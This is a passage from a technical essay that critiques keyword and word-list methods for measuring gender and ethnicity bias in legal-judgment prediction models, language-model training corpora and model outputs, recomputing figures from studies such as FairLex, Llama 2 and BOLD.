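This comparison cannot show whether a model treats women and men differently. Suppose the 931 cases include 400 with a female applicant and 400 with a male one. One model predicts a violation in 300 of the women's cases and 100 of the men's, and another does the reverse. The two models have 50-point gender gaps in opposite directions, but both predict a violation in 400 of these 800 cases, all of which are in the protected group. If their other predictions are the same, they have the same demographic parity difference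 (DPD).

A training case quoted in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "FairLex"* shows how the two rules differ. The text first introduces K., who "had a daughter, P., and a son, M." *FairLex* has no gender label for this case, but El Kacemi and colleagues' rule would put it in the protected group because it mentions the children.

| | Chalkidis and colleagues | El Kacemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
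| What the rule accepts | A gendered word tied to the applicant | Any of 40 gendered words |
| Groups compared | Male and female applicants | Cases with and without a listed word |
| Cases counted | 9,000 training cases | 1,000 test cases |
| Group sizes | 4,407 male, 1,287 female, 3,306 unidentified | 931 with, 69 without |
| Main measure | Macro-F1 | DPD |

The group sizes in the table come from different splits, so they can't be compared directly. *HALF* reuses the *FairLex* labels for the test cases, which makes a comparison possible there. It gives the share without a gender label as 38.6% in one sentence and 47% in another. Even the lower figure means 386 of the 1,000 test cases had no label. At most 69 of those contain none of the listed words, so at least 317 contain gendered words but got no label from the applicant-tied patterns. El Kacemi and colleagues' rule places all of these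 in the protected group.

### Gaps in both directions

El Kacemi and colleagues trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to predict violations. They based their conclusions on the seven articles with more than 37 violations in the test set. The gender DPD averaged 0.149 over these articles and five training runs. The gaps were largest for property rights (0.325) and Article 6 (0.318).

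These gaps are absolute values, so they don't show which group had more positive predictions. In most cases the direction can be worked out, because each rate must be a whole number of cases divided by 931 or 69, and El Kacemi and colleagues give the gaps to four decimal places. For Article 6, for example, 244 of 931 and 40 of 69 give the published gap of 0.3176. The gaps below come from a single training run, and the counts are examples that fit:

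| Article | DPD (95% interval) | Positive, with a listed word | Positive, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property rights | 0.325 (0.205 to 0.441) | 89 of 931 | 29 of 69 |
| Fair trial (6) | 0.318 (0.199 to 0.430) | 244 of 931 | 40 of 69 |
| Torture and ill-treatment (3) | 0.219 (0.167 to 0.264) | 231 of 931 | 2 of 69 |
| Liberty (5) | 0.152 (0.093 to 0.201) | 182 of 931 | 3 of 69 |
| Private and family life (8) | 0.084 (0.033 to 0.122) | 105 of 931 | 2 of 69 |

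Other counts would also fit, but for these five articles the direction of the gap is hard to dispute. It would reverse only if the model predicted a violation of the article in at least 600 of the 1,000 cases, whereas the Court found between 122 and 299. For the other two articles, on the right to life and freedom of expression, the gaps are small and could be in either direction.

Cases without a listed word have far more positive predictions for property rights and fair trials, and far fewer for torture, detention and family life. The mean DPD of 0.149 does not show this pattern because it averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction.

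At least part of the pattern comes from the Court's own findings. If a share π of a group's cases has a true violation, the group's rate of positive predictions is

π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

If π, the rate at which the Court found a violation, were the same in both groups, the demographic parity difference (DPD) would be a weighted average of the true-positive gap and the false-positive gap. It couldn't exceed the larger of those gaps, which is the equalized odds difference (EOD). But in the same run, the DPD is 0.318 for Article 6 and 0.325 for property rights, while the EOD is 0.201 and 0.210. The Court must therefore have found these violations at different rates in the two groups, so even a perfect model would have a nonzero DPD.

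The model's input may not have included the words that decide the groups. The model takes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and El Kacemi and colleagues gave it the first and last 256 tokens of longer cases. About 80% of the training cases exceed the limit. If the only "she" in a long case comes in the middle, the rule finds it even though the model never received it.

The disparate impact ratio (DI) is much less stable than DPD here. Across the same seven articles and five runs, it averaged 2.44 for the ordinary model and 3.56 after an attempt to remove bias, while DPD hardly changed. DI can change sharply with a single prediction when one group has very few positive ones. For Article 3, the model made positive predictions for 231 of 931 judgments in one group and 2 of 69 in the other, which gives a ratio of 8.6. One fewer positive prediction in the smaller group would raise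 the ratio to 17.1, and one more would lower it to 5.7.

The small group also affects DPD, because even an unbiased model would show some absolute gap by chance. But chance alone is a poor explanation for gaps of more than 30 points, so it is more useful to examine what kind of cases the 69 are.

### Whether company applicants explain part of the gaps

One possible explanation is that many of the 69 cases come from companies. The European Court of Human Rights accepts complaints from organisations, and its *Application Form* (2014) has a separate section for a "company, NGO, association or other legal entity". A judgment about a company can easily contain none of the 40 words, as in the invented sentence "The applicant company, a brewery in Riga, complained that the tax office had seized its bank account." If the judgment names the director, it may use "Mr Ozols", and "Mr" isn't on the list.

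This would fit the direction of the gaps. A company can lose property or have an unfair trial, but the police can't torture or detain it, and it has no family life.

Another explanation would fit almost as well. Some individuals complain mainly about slow court proceedings or a state's failure to pay a court-ordered debt. Judgments in these cases would also concern fair trials and property. They may be short and refer only to "the applicant", and short documents are less likely to contain a listed word. Cases with several applicants, whom the drafter calls "they", could end up in the same group.

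Reading the 69 cases would show how much each explanation contributes. At the training set's median length of 984 words, they would total about 68,000 words, which would take less than a day to read, and the first paragraph would often be enough to tell a company from a person. The auditor could then remove companies from both groups and recalculate the gaps. Suppose 30 of the 69 were companies, and the model predicted a property violation for 20 of them. It would then have predicted one for 9 of the other 39 cases, or 23%. If the larger group contained no companies, its rate would stay at about 10%, and the gap would fall from 32 points to about 14.

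Companies matter less for the *FairLex* results, because a correct pattern leaves their cases in the unidentified group, which the reported scores exclude.

### Named-entity recognition as a check

El Kacemi and colleagues also audited ethnicity, comparing the 136 test cases that match their list of ethnicity and minority terms with the other 864. This comparison makes more sense than the one for gender, because the list contains mostly words for minorities and the other cases don't mention them.

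To test whether their conclusions depended on simple word matching, they regrouped the cases using named-entity recognition, software that marks the names of people, places, organisations and national, religious or ethnic groups in a text. A case now counted as protected only if the software marked a phrase as an entity and that phrase matched a minority or ethnic group. The protected group shrank from 136 cases to 59.

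El Kacemi and colleagues don't explain which cases dropped out. Some were probably false matches, such as "race" in an account of a car race or "minority" in "minority shareholder". Others may have been correct matches. "Refugee" and "asylum" aren't names, so the software would normally ignore them even when the applicant is a refugee.

The main result was similar under both rules. For each of the seven articles in each of five runs, the researchers calculated how much their attempt to remove bias changed the DPD, with a 95% interval. The interval included zero in 29 of 35 results with word matching and in 25 with named-entity recognition. If there were no real changes and the intervals captured all the noise, about 33 would include zero. The extra results whose intervals exclude zero don't show a consistent direction of change across runs, so they probably reflect differences between training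 runs, which the intervals don't cover.

The check shows that the result doesn't depend on one way of finding ethnic terms, but not that either grouping is right, because both rules match terms regardless of whom they describe. If a police officer complains about an unfair trial after a conviction for beating a Roma man, both rules put the officer's case in the protected group because of the word "Roma". El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that both rules infer group membership from text.

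They didn't repeat the gender audit this way, and doing so would have helped little, because named-entity recognition finds names but normally skips "she", "wife" and "daughter". An earlier study of the same court, *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019), has the same limit. It tested whether models relied on demographic information by replacing every recognised entity with a general tag, such as "LOCATION" for "Kharkiv". The best model's macro-F1 fell from 82.0 to 80.1, and most of the others changed less. The pronouns and family words stayed in the text, so the models could still detect an applicant's gender.

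### What survives of the finding on debiasing

El Kacemi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether debiasing, or training a model in a way meant to make it fairer, would reduce the gaps. Their method draws on a theory that stereotypes vary along two dimensions, warmth and competence. During training, it pushes apart the model's internal representations of opposites such as "sincere" and "dishonest" or "skilled" and "unskilled". They decided in advance that a reduction in DPD of at least 0.05 would be meaningful.

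The gender DPD rose from 0.149 to 0.156, and the ethnicity DPD fell from 0.119 to 0.117. Pairing the same words at random also had no clear effect, nor did a more conventional method that pushes apart pairs such as "man" and "woman". El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that debiasing didn't reduce disparity for gender or ethnicity.

For gender, the result shows only that debiasing didn't change the gap between cases with and without gendered words. There was little reason to expect it would, especially if the gap comes from companies or procedural complaints. The method could have halved or doubled the difference between women and men without changing the total number of positive predictions in the protected group. El Kacemi and colleagues present the test with "man" and "woman" as a test on the axis the method was designed for, but its groups don't separate women from men either.

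The finding on ethnicity is stronger, but labelling errors could hide a real improvement. Suppose half of the 136 cases really have a minority applicant, and so do 5% of the other 864. If the errors are unrelated to the predictions, the gap measured with the rule is only 45% of the true gap. A debiasing method that reduced the true gap by 10 points would then appear to reduce it by 4.5, just under the 5-point threshold.

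Two other results don't depend on the groups. Debiasing didn't improve the model's overall accuracy. Macro-F1 was 0.670 before and 0.656 after, a difference within the variation between runs. Debiasing also made explanations of the model's predictions less faithful. The researchers used SHAP to pick out the tokens that mattered most for a prediction, then hid all the others. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should barely change. With only the top 1% of tokens visible, the predicted probability shifted by an average of 0.129 before debiasing and 0.160 after, and the shift grew in all five runs.

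El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that a change in explanations is not evidence of a change in fairness. The gender results can't support this conclusion because they lack a valid measure of fairness. The ethnicity results give it some support, though they are subject to labelling errors.

*FairLex* suggests that training methods can affect the gender gap when the groups are men and women. Chalkidis and colleagues tried Group DRO, which gives more weight to the group on which the model is doing worse. The lower-scoring group's macro-F1 rose from 54.4 to 55.0, but the average of the two groups fell from 57.5 to 56.3. The gap therefore narrowed mainly because the higher-scoring group lost about three points. The test set contains few women's cases, so even this change may be noise. The method and measure also differ from those of El Kacemi and colleagues, so the two results don't contradict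 each other.

El Kacemi and colleagues call the keyword groups an imperfect proxy, rest their fairness conclusions mainly on ethnicity, and warn that their result isn't evidence that the model is unbiased. But they treat imbalance as the problem with the gender groups, when the more basic problem is that men and women are in the same group, which balancing the groups wouldn't fix.

### Using the Court's own records

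El Kacemi and colleagues say that the most important next step is to replace keywords with structured case metadata, which records facts in separate database fields. *FairLex* shows the advantage. Chalkidis and colleagues took the defendant state from the Court's public database and have a label for all 9,000 training cases, but they had to extract gender from the text and have it for only 63%.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Application Form* (2022) asks individual applicants to mark their sex as male or female. Chalkidis and colleagues took the state and the date of judgment from the public database, but not gender, so the database probably doesn't include it, and auditors would need the Court to release that information in some form.

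Records from a form with two boxes can't identify non-binary applicants, and a case with several applicants would still need a label for each one. But with these records, nobody would have to guess whether "his wife" refers to an applicant. The form also has separate sections for individuals and organisations, so the same records could show how many of the 69 cases came from companies.

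## Counts of gendered words in training data and model outputs

An auditor who doubts a keyword rule can usually read some of the court judgments it labelled, but the text used to train language models is far too large to read or label in full. One version of Common Crawl, a collection of pages copied from the web, has 642 million documents, and many of them, such as recipes and product listings, aren't about any particular person. Auditors of these corpora usually count gendered words instead of labelling documents. The totals describe the wording, and drawing conclusions about women and men from them requires further assumptions.

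### Documents that contain "she" or "he"

Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, one of its language models, counted the documents that contain each kind of pronoun. Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, used the same lists on four public collections. Their program puts each document into lower case, splits it into words and looks for matches with three lists:

- she, her, hers, herself
- he, him, his, himself
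- they, them, their, theirs, theirself, themself, themselves

This is an any-match rule applied three times, so a document can count for more than one list. The Novak paragraph, for example, counts as both a "she" and a "he" document.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its language model of that name, has similar figures for the English part of the training data, but with a different denominator. It reports that 28.45% of documents contain a "she" pronoun and 50.73% a "he" pronoun, but only among the 75.23% that contain at least one listed pronoun, including "they". Multiplying by 0.7523 gives shares of all documents, which makes the figures comparable with the others:

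| Collection | She | He | They | He ÷ she |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM training data | 14% | 30% | 41% | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 training data | 21% | 38% | 65% | 1.8 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | 48% | 71% | 1.8 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 24% | 53% | 65% | 2.2 |
| English Wikipedia | 14% | 39% | 34% | 2.7 |
| Hacker News (technology forum) | 7% | 27% | 60% | 3.8 |

"He" is more common in every collection. With this many documents, chance can't explain the difference, but the size of the ratio is hard to interpret because it depends on document length. If "he" pronouns made up 4 in every 1,000 words and "she" pronouns 2, and they occurred independently, 33% of 100-word documents would contain "he" and 18% would contain "she", a ratio of 1.8. Among 1,000-word documents, the figures would be 98% and 86%, a ratio of 1.1. Real pronouns cluster, which weakens the effect, but some of the difference between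 Hacker News and Common Crawl could still come from length.

The shares also don't show how many documents contain both pronouns. In Llama 2's data, the share of documents with "he" but not "she" could be from 17% to 38%.

### Gendered words in model outputs

In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) counted gendered words in text written by models. They took the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about occupations, such as "A flight nurse is a registered", and had three early language models (GPT-2, BERT and CTRL) continue them. Their list has nine masculine words (he, him, his, himself, he's, man, men, boy, boys) and the nine feminine equivalents, and they labeled each text by whichever set of words appeared more often.

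Across all their measures, Dhamala and colleagues classified only 6.57% of the occupation texts as male or female. Of GPT-2's 4,153 texts about science and technology, the word list labelled 127 male and 17 female. Of its 1,173 texts about healthcare, it labelled 31 male and 52 female. Both results follow familiar stereotypes, but they cover fewer than 10% of the texts in each group, because the word list left the rest neutral.

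These texts mostly describe an imagined member of an occupation, so there is usually no real person whose gender the rule could get wrong. The rule can still count gendered words that refer to someone else, such as "women" in "A midwife cares for women during pregnancy", which refers to the patients.

Dhamala and colleagues also used a word embedding, which represents words as points in space so that related words lie close together. One of their measures labels a text by its most strongly gendered word, judged by closeness to "she" or "he". This can give different results from the word list. For Wikipedia's own sentences about industry and manufacturing, the word list gave 23 male texts and 17 female ones, while the embedding measure gave 29 male and 36 female. Dhamala and colleagues compared their measures with crowdworkers' labels for 1,020 occupation texts and reported that the measures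 agree well with human judgement.

On the embedding measure, 264 of BERT's texts are male and 290 are female. Yet the male-to-female ratio averages 1.25 across the four groups of occupations, which suggests the opposite lean. Science and technology pulls the average up with a ratio of 2.9, although it contributes only 78 of these texts.

### Why nouns and pronouns can disagree

In the Llama 2 data, "he" pronouns appear in more documents than "she" pronouns, but "female" appears in more documents than "male". Of the documents that contain a listed term for gender or sex, 50.0% contain "female" and 39.1% contain "male". Esiobu and colleagues found the same reversal in three of their four collections. In Common Crawl, for example, "female" appears in 3.49% of documents and "male" in 2.70%. Only in Hacker News does "male" appear in more documents than "female".

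Both papers suggest that writers treat men as the default and mention gender when someone departs from it. A reporter may write "a female pilot" but rarely "a male pilot". An auditor who counted only "female" and "male" could therefore conclude that women are well represented, when "female" is common partly because writers see women as exceptions.

Family words can also reverse the result. The sentence "Before he left for work, the engineer kissed his wife and called his mother" contains three masculine pronouns, two feminine nouns and no other gendered words.

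*The GENDER-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) counted nouns and ignored pronouns. It started with about 30 English nouns for people and relatives, such as "woman", "father" and "parent", grouped them as feminine, masculine or unspecified, and divided the number of matches in each group by the total number of words. In a sample of English Common Crawl, feminine nouns made up 0.120% of words and masculine nouns 0.115%. In the pronoun count for Common Crawl, "he" appeared in 1.8 times as many documents as "she". The choice of words may explain this difference, but perhaps not all of it, because the two studies also used different versions of the data, and one measured shares of words while the other measured shares of documents.

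Only 9.4% of the English documents contained any of the nouns, gendered or neutral. Together, the nouns make up 0.478% of words. If they occurred independently, a match rate of 9.4% would imply documents of about 21 words. So either the sample consisted mostly of short fragments, or the nouns were concentrated in a small share of the documents.

### The same nouns in 55 languages

Muller and colleagues had native speakers translate the nouns into 54 other languages. The translators could add synonyms and grammatical forms, and they assigned each word to a class by its meaning, so German *Mädchen* counts as feminine.

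Some words fit more than one class. Spanish *padres* can mean "fathers" or "parents", and *abuelos* can mean "grandfathers" or "grandparents", so *abuelos* is on both the masculine and the unspecified lists. A sentence about someone's parents can therefore add to the masculine count. Lithuanian has no neutral word for "siblings", so a translator has to write "brothers and sisters", which adds one to each gender's count.

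Other matches have nothing to do with people. In Vietnamese, *ba* means both "father" and "three", so the program counted a father in a news story that said a pharmacy chain had changed owners three years earlier. Vietnamese had the highest coverage of any language, with matches in up to 45.7% of texts, and some of those matches are probably the number three.

Korean had the lowest coverage, between 1.7% and 2.5% depending on the dataset. One of the datasets, FLORES, consists of the same sentences translated into many languages, so the texts mention the same people. Yet the published percentages imply 131 matches in English and 17 in Korean (six feminine, nine masculine and two unspecified). This is probably because Korean attaches particles to nouns, so a search for the bare noun misses many of its forms. Estonian case endings cause a similar problem, and the translators listed so many forms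 that the Estonian word list is about seven times the average length.

Translation can also introduce gender. Spanish and Catalan translations of an English headline about a shark that injured a "13-year-old" made the victim a boy. Muller and colleagues warn that the figures can't be compared between languages, because the word lists aren't equivalent and languages divide text into words differently. Comparing corpora in the same language is safer. Lithuanian text, for example, leans masculine in news and feminine in Common Crawl.

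Even within one language, some of the gaps could be due to chance. In the English version of FLORES, feminine nouns are 0.121% of words and masculine nouns 0.065%, but these percentages represent only 28 and 15 words out of 23,211. The standard error of the difference is about

√(28 + 15) / 23,211 = 0.00028

or 0.028 percentage points, half the size of the gap. Muller and colleagues apparently print the gap as a percentage (0.056) and its standard error as a fraction (0.0003), which makes the gap look about 100 times more certain than it is. They classify English as leaning masculine in a set of news sentences where the gap is 0.037 points, little more than one standard error. Their finding that 30 of 45 languages lean masculine in that dataset may therefore include several that are roughly balanced.

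### Finding the words that refer to people in Spanish

Every Spanish noun has a grammatical gender, including those for tables (feminine) and books (masculine), so counts of masculine and feminine nouns mostly reflect a text's vocabulary rather than the gender of the people it mentions. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to find the words that refer to people. For each sentence, the model listed every noun and pronoun except surnames, marked whether it referred to a person, and gave its grammatical gender. The prompt included five worked examples.

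They applied this to two samples of 1,000 sentences from each of four collections that have matching English text. The first sample from the European Parliament had 3,531 masculine words and 3,131 feminine ones, a ratio of 1.1 to 1. Only 677 of these words referred to people, 541 masculine and 136 feminine, a ratio of 4 to 1.

For the English versions, they counted the 18 words from Dhamala and colleagues. The table gives the number of masculine words per feminine word in each sample:

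| Collection | English, 18 listed words | Spanish, words for people |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | 1.39 and 1.46 | 3.98 and 3.94 |
| Web pages (CCAligned) | 1.07 and 1.07 | 4.03 and 4.54 |
| Global Voices news site | 1.43 and 1.43 | 4.48 and 4.39 |
| WMT news | 3.08 and 3.44 | 6.04 and 5.22 |

The Spanish ratios are higher throughout, but this doesn't show that Spanish texts mention more men than their English versions. Derner and colleagues advise caution because the methods differ. In the first sample of web pages, the English count found 31 words and the Spanish method found 307. The English list leaves out "doctor" and "president", while the Spanish method counts the equivalent nouns and gives each one a gender.

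To validate the method, the researchers annotated 100 Spanish sentences from the European Parliament by hand and ran the model on them five times. A word counted as correct only if the model found it and correctly identified its gender and whether it referred to a person. Average precision was 89.5%, recall 91.0% and overall accuracy 89.4%. The recall figure excludes words that the model found but misclassified. These figures imply that the model misclassified about 2% of the words it correctly located, and that most errors were missed or extra words.

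The scores support the ratios less than they seem to, because they cover all nouns and pronouns, only about a tenth of which refer to people. At the rates in the larger samples, 100 sentences would contain about 70 words for people, 14 of them feminine. The model could make many mistakes on those 14 without much effect on its overall score. The validation also covered only parliamentary text, and the researchers used the same sentences to refine their prompt.

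Small errors in deciding which words refer to people can also change the ratio. Suppose the model wrongly marked 1% of the 5,989 other words in the first parliamentary sample as referring to people, half of them masculine and half feminine. Removing these 60 words would leave about 511 masculine words and 106 feminine ones, raising the ratio from 4.0 to 4.8.

### Whether a masculine plural counts as male

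Spanish traditionally uses the masculine plural for mixed groups, so *doctores* can refer to male doctors or to doctors of any gender. Derner and colleagues count it as masculine either way. They argue that the convention makes women less visible and that current guidance favors naming both genders, as in *doctoras y doctores*.

That is a reasonable way to measure how often Spanish uses masculine forms, but the result isn't a ratio of men to women. Suppose a text refers to individual women 20 times, to individual men 20 times and to mixed groups 60 times, always with a masculine plural. This method would count 80 masculine references and 20 feminine ones, or 4 to 1, although the text mentions individual women and men equally often.

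Derner and colleagues suggest that the high ratio in the news samples shows that journalism remains "male-driven", and they connect the lower ratio in parliamentary text with the institution's commitment to gender equality. The counts can't support either explanation because they don't separate mixed groups from men. The first sample of ordinary web pages also has almost the same ratio as the parliamentary text.

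Some feminine words don't indicate women either. *Persona* ("person") and *víctima* ("victim") are always feminine, whoever they describe. Derner and colleagues found that such fixed-gender words make up 5.8% of the words for people, with 258 counted as feminine and 92 as masculine. The 258 are nearly a quarter of the feminine words for people. Excluding all the fixed-gender words would raise the overall ratio of masculine to feminine words from 4.6 to 5.9.

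### Counting people and meanings

The pronoun counts for PaLM and Llama 2 are three to four years old, and the models that Dhamala and colleagues tested are older. Outsiders can repeat such counts only if a developer releases its training data. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an open training corpus, notes that Google reported similar statistics for PaLM 2, but that almost nothing was public about the training data for Anthropic's Claude.

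Two 2025 studies of news text count people as well as words. *taz2024full* (2025) finds that in the German newspaper *taz*'s 2023 texts, women are 47% of the people with an identified pronoun and receive 45% of the mentions. A separate 2023 news analysis in *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025) puts women at 43% of people and 39% of mentions. In both, the average man is mentioned more often than the average woman. A word count alone can't show whether a text mentions more men or mentions the same men more often. *taz2024full* also reports generic masculines separately, which avoids the problem in the Spanish ratios. But both analyses sort people into "she" and "he" only and depend on software to link each pronoun to the right person.

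Other researchers use language models to separate the meanings of a word, which the older word counts couldn't do. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of science fiction and general fiction, used three language models to label the sense of each "man" or "men", such as humanity or a male person, and people checked a sample.

Plain word counts are still in use. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) applies a long list of gendered words to Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a set of example requests and answers for training models to follow instructions. Feminine nouns and pronouns are more common than masculine ones in this dataset, whereas masculine pronouns are more common in web text. The list includes "ma" and "queen", so an "MA" degree or the band Queen could be counted as feminine if the search ignores capital letters.

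Researchers can also measure a model's pronoun predictions directly. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduces models trained on the same public data with different methods, and tests which pronouns they predict in sentences about occupations. Models trained to fill in hidden words predicted neutral pronouns more often than those trained to predict the next word, although both kinds strongly favoured masculine pronouns. Word counts in the training data couldn't have revealed this difference, because both kinds were trained on the same data.

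### When the question is about language

The best defence of word counts is that some audits are about words. Derner and colleagues cite a distinction between language that ignores women, language that defines them narrowly and language that depreciates them, and argue that counting measures the first. If an auditor wants to know how often a corpus uses "she", there is no target person to misidentify, and a "she" in a quotation is as relevant as any other. Counting *doctores* as masculine is also correct if the question is how often writers use masculine forms.

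The same reasoning applies to studies of how models phrase things. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) measures how often models use masculine forms as a default. In its first experiment, the estimated rate of gender-inclusive wording was below 1% for each of six models, and the rate of neutral wording was between 9% and 13%. The study concerns the wording itself, so it doesn't require guessing a real person's gender.

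*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) tried to control gendered wording by switching off small parts of a model. The researchers asked models to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form, and counted gendered words to see whether the intervention helped. Because a word list can miss subtler forms of bias, they also had two people judge 200 rewrites. The judges found the intended gender in 99.0% and 94.4% of the rewrites with the intervention, compared with 85.4% and 86.9% without it.

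Even for questions about language, a count is only useful if the words mean what the auditor thinks they mean, and Vietnamese *ba* often means something else. A count also doesn't measure how a text describes women, since "she won the case" and "she lost the case" each add one to the total for "she".

Word counts alone are not enough to predict a model's behaviour. *Llama 2* raises the possibility that a model trained on fewer "she" pronouns learns less about their contexts and produces "he" more often. Esiobu and colleagues looked for a related pattern across gender, race, religion and age. They compared how unevenly the terms for each characteristic appeared in common corpora with how much bias two chatbots had shown on that characteristic, and found no strong relationship. Age terms had the most uneven frequencies, but one of the chatbots showed less bias on age than on any of the other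 three. With only four characteristics, and corpora that don't match the chatbots' training data, this test could easily have missed a real link.

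## Experiments that change the word list or the labels

An auditor's choice of words can determine which gender looks more common, as in the Common Crawl counts. Some researchers measure the effect of this choice by keeping the text and the model fixed and changing only the word list. Others start with people whose group is known, replace the true labels with guesses, and recalculate the fairness metrics.

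Most experiments on word lists measure association, meaning how closely a model links gendered words to other words. They don't label documents, and a list that works well for measuring association can work badly as a keyword rule.

### Where word lists come from

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, seven extracted words from a corpus, six borrowed words from the social sciences, and five chose words by hand. Some papers used more than one method. The papers didn't always explain their choices, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno couldn't find the full list. Some lists also include words for the group being tested. One for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether a model links women with domestic work partly compares words for women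 with each other.

*[Re] Badder Seeds* (Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022), which repeats the study, prints six lists from the "female" category. Four of them have only "woman", "girl" and "she" in common. The fifth consists of words like "nun", "governess" and "saleswoman", and shares no words with the three shortest lists. The sixth contains stereotypically female roles, such as "nanny" and "nurse", rather than words for women.

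The applicant in the Novak paragraph is a man, but the first four lists, used as any-match rules, would all label it female because each contains "her", "mother" or "wife". The other two lists wouldn't, but they would miss most women because neither contains a pronoun.

### How far bias scores move

Antoniak and Mimno trained word embeddings on book reviews and measured how close each of the six lists was to a set of unpleasant words, such as "jail" and "poverty". All six lists gave similar scores for reviews of romance novels, but the scores varied widely for reviews of history and biography. A researcher testing whether women are portrayed more negatively in one genre than in another could find no clear difference or a large one, depending on the list. Van der Togt and colleagues wrote their own program because the original code wasn't public, and they also found that the scores varied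 greatly.

Antoniak and Mimno also tested how well a pair of lists separates feminine words from masculine ones. They ranked a model's whole vocabulary along a line from one list to the other, then measured the distance between the two lists' average ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, lists of family words such as "sister" and "brother" scored 0.91. Another published pair, with words like "sororal", "witches" and "wizards", scored 0.38.

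One common association measure needs matched pairs of words, such as "man" with "woman" and "he" with "she". When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs without changing the words, the single dominant direction that the method uses to represent gender disappeared. Keyword rules don't have this problem because they don't use pairs.

The length of a list can matter too. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, tested whether BERT-large links nine groups of positive traits more strongly with men or with women. They put gendered words and trait words into short sentences such as "my father is a cautious person". They first used 94 pairs of gendered words, then only seven common pairs, such as "daughter" and "son".

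All nine scores leaned towards men with both lists, but were lower with the shorter one. In percentage terms, extroversion fell the most, from 0.71 to 0.11, and openness the least, from 0.35 to 0.31. The median drop was 61%. Emotional stability had the largest score with the long list (1.01, compared with 0.28 with the short one), while order had the largest with the short list (0.42, compared with 0.69 with the long one).

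Shrestha and colleagues call the results "slightly sensitive" to the choice of words, because gender explained at most a small share of the variation in scores with either list. That description is reasonable for judging whether the model has a large bias. But if one study used the long list before a debiasing attempt and another used the short list afterwards, the model would seem to have improved even if it hadn't changed. The choice of sentences affected the scores even more than the choice of words. Empathy scored 2.49 in sentences without the word "personality" and 0.07 in sentences with it.

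### Newer checks on word lists

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four vision-language models pictures of workers whose gender isn't visible. They compared the models' internal representations of each picture with 21 feminine and 21 masculine terms. To check whether the results depended on these terms, they repeated the analysis with 28 pronouns and role nouns per gender, and then with about 100 first names per gender. The paper prints both alternative lists but no scores for them, so the size of any change is unknown.

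The paper reports that randomly reassigning the gender of each term removed 98% of the signal. The score therefore depends on the terms being sorted correctly by gender, but this doesn't show that another sensible list would give the same score. The alternative lists would behave very differently as keyword rules. For example, the names-only list counts "Jordan" as masculine, and it would label a court judgment by any first name in the text, including that of a witness or official.

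In *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) used 20 pairs of gendered words to measure how closely Japanese books and magazines linked women with home, work and politics in each year from 1900 to 1998. For each year, they made 1,000 new versions of their lists by drawing words from the originals at random, so that some words appeared more than once and others dropped out. The resulting 95% intervals were too narrow to see on their graphs.

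They had left five words, such as "housewife" and "maid", out of the home list because these words are gendered by definition. Adding them raised the average female association by 13%, from 0.0068 to 0.0077, and hardly changed the trend over time. The increase would probably have been larger if two of the five hadn't been words for "husband".

Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that resampling can't show whether a different reasonable list would give the same results. Each new version of a 20-word list leaves out about seven words on average, but never includes a word the researchers didn't think of. If El Kacemi and colleagues had resampled their 40 words, for example, no version would have contained "Mrs".

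Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, used a language model, GPT-4.1, to write the lists. They set six conditions for each word:

- It refers to a group or to a member of the group.
- It is spelled correctly.
- It is unambiguous.
- It isn't merely associated with the group, which rules out "nurse".
- It isn't a compound with a neutral word, such as "male developer".
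- It isn't a name.

GPT-4.1 produced 1,154 feminine and 1,358 masculine words. The researchers selected the 324 pairs with the most common words in their corpus. One researcher then checked these pairs by hand and rejected 182, including "manageress" and "manager". The remaining 142 pairs cover only about 56% of a published list that had passed the same check.

The choice of words made almost no difference to the researchers' measure, which counts gendered words in text. With two groups, the score is the distance between the masculine share of gendered words and 50%. It was 0.216 for their corpus, so 71.6% of the gendered words were masculine. When they added words to the list in order of frequency, the score changed by less than 0.00001 once the list reached 30 words, presumably because a few pronouns make up most of the gendered words counted.

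A rare word can matter much more for labelling documents than for measuring the masculine share of a corpus. In a corpus with a million gendered words, counting ten more uses of "widow" would change the masculine share by less than 0.00001, but those uses could be the only clue to the applicant's gender in ten judgments. Görge and colleagues also recommend longer lists for finding individual sentences about a group.

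A word can also meet all six conditions and still mislead in court judgments, as "wife" does.

### When a more accurate labeller gives a worse estimate

Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, changed the labels instead of the words. They used UCI Adult, a dataset of US incomes that records each person's gender. They trained one model to predict income and kept it fixed, then trained seven classifiers to guess gender from the other information. With the recorded genders, the gap in the income model's true-positive rates was 0.1149. The guessed genders gave these estimates:

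| Gender classifier | Accuracy | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.46% | 0.1243 |
| Logistic regression, all columns | 84.29% | 0.1450 |
| Support vector machine | 83.80% | 0.2045 |
| Logistic regression, five columns | 83.43% | 0.1352 |
| Logistic regression, four columns | 83.43% | 0.1454 |
| Neural network | 83.35% | 0.1025 |
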